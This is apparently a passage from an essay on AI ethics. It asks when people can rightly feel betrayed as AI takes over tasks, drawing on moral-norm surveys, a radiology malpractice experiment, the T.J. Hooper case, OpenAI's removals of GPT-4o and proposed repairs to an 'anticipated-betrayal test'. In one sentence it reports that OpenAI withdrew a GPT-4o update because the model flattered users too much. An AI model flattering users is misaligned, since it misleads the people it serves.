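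*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tests the theory that opinion moves over time towards the side with the better claim to prevent harm, treat people fairly or leave them free. It compares the arguments on 33 moral issues with survey trends from 94 societies. If the theory holds for AI, a deployer could check which side has the better arguments about harm, fairness and freedom before deciding that opposition will fade. Faster payments to sick people would be a strong argument for automation, while lower costs for the insurer would be a weak one. But even an argument about harm can persuade people of something false, so the theory is better at predicting changes in opinion than at justifying them.

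Elster offered another way to tell the two apart. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the lost option comes back, whereas someone who has learned from trying both will usually keep her new preference. Suppose 12% of a clinic's patients objected when AI took over the follow-up calls, and three years later only 3% still complain. The clinic could pick some patients at random and offer them a human caller with no additional wait. If about 3% accept, most of the early objectors have probably come to terms with AI for good reasons. If 12% accept, the clinic was wrong to take the drop in complaints as agreement.

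The experiment would work less well for patients who have only ever spoken to AI. They might choose AI because it is familiar, or a human out of curiosity, so the clinic should let them try both before asking them to choose. The clinic also has to run the experiment while it still employs people who can make the calls. Once they have all left, it becomes much harder to find out whether patients miss talking to a person.

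Who did the persuading also matters, though an interested party can be right. Life insurers had a financial interest in making their product respectable, and they were right that it helped widows. But a deployer should not rely on a change of attitude that depends on advertising and disappears when people see the evidence.

### When people feel betrayed by a lack of AI

As AI becomes normal, people may also feel betrayed when someone fails to use it. In a 2025 experiment by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, Americans judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About three quarters sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled an AI system that flagged the problem, compared with roughly 60% when the radiologist had made the same mistake without AI. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they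 were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

The question was about legal blame, and the radiologist had ignored AI rather than refused to use it, but the result shows how an available system can raise the standard that people apply to a professional. A patient whose cancer went undetected could reasonably feel let down if she learned that the hospital had software that would have found it but left it switched off to spare other people's feelings.

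Courts have faced this question with older technology. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that would have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so its usual practice can't be the final measure of what it owes. His reasoning also counters circularity, because it means a practice doesn't become acceptable just by being common.

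People can also feel betrayed when a company takes away an AI system they use. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning most users. Some users thought of GPT-4o as a friend and described its removal as a bereavement or a betrayal. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later.

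The two removals differ in what OpenAI had said beforehand. In August, users could complain that the removal was sudden, but they had little reason to think the company owed them the model indefinitely. By January, OpenAI had promised plenty of notice, and users could reasonably argue that two weeks wasn't enough. Their strong attachment doesn't by itself show that OpenAI should have kept the model. People can become loyal to a product for reasons that are bad for them, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

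These cases show a gap in the anticipated-betrayal test, which can forbid automating a task but never forbid leaving it to a person. If the test covered both, the prediction version could forbid every option. In a ward where some patients would feel betrayed by an AI diagnosis and others by the lack of one, no single arrangement would pass. The warrant version is easier to apply here, because the hospital can ask what it promised and what competent care now requires. What competent care requires will and should change as AI improves.

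### Three possible repairs

A defender of the test could try to keep deployers from benefiting from expectations they created. The test could use the expectations the affected person had when they gave their trust. It could instead count a change in expectations only if people had a say in it and could refuse it. A third option is to count only expectations that serve the purpose of the setting. The table shows what each version implies after AI has openly done a task for twenty years.

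| Routine use of AI | Baseline when trust was given | Change people could refuse | Purpose of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer refuses claims without human review | Only customers from before the change can complain | Customers can complain if all insurers do the same | They can complain if the system handles claims badly |
| Software does the second reading of a mammogram | Only women screened before the change can complain | Women can complain if they had no say or alternative | No complaint if the software is accurate |
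| A friend sends an AI-written condolence message | An old friend can complain | The friend can complain, since nobody asked him | The friend can complain if he got no real attention |

The first repair is attractive because it works like a contract. An insurer can't sell a woman a policy with human review and then tell her, when she falls ill, that nobody expects human review any more. But new customers arrive with new expectations. If 15% of customers leave each year, only about 20% of the original ones remain after ten years (0.85¹⁰), and the deployer can wait for the rest to leave. The repair also protects too much. A woman who had her first mammogram in 1995 trusted a clinic that used film, but that doesn't entitle her to have the clinic keep using it. To avoid this, the baseline has to be what the clinic committed to, not everything she expected.

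The second repair deals with resignation more directly. It fits the historical cases fairly well, since nobody had to buy life insurance or conceive through IVF, and most people came to approve of them anyway. A claimant whose employer chose her insurer had no such freedom, so her silence should count for little. But few social changes fully meet this condition. Nobody voted to replace letters with email, and children never agree to the customs they are born into. Some changes also affect people who refuse them. If most condolence messages come from AI, a man may write his own and his friends may still doubt that he wrote it.

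In a sensible version of this repair, people choosing AI when they could easily have kept a human would be a good reason to believe that the old expectation no longer serves a purpose. If they had no choice, the deployer would have to justify the change in some other way, for example by showing that patients are healthier. Representatives of patients or customers could also take part in the decision, which would give people some say even where individuals can't opt out.

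Tying expectations to purposes does the most to stop the drift. It explains why a patient might have no complaint after twenty years of accurate software, while a claimant would still have one after twenty years of careless refusals. But it needs a separate rule for explicit promises, and the socially disruptive technologies that concern Prégent can unsettle purposes too. For example, an influential insurer might persuade the public that the purpose of insurance was always to keep premiums low.

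The tasks that serve a lasting purpose can also change over time. Suppose that in twenty years everyone has AI write their condolence messages and everyone knows it. The messages might then become like printed cards, which console people a little and offend nobody. A bereaved man would have no good reason to feel betrayed by one. But he would need his friends' attention as much as ever, and they would have to show it in another way, perhaps by phoning or visiting. A friend who sent only the message would be following the new custom but might still let him down.
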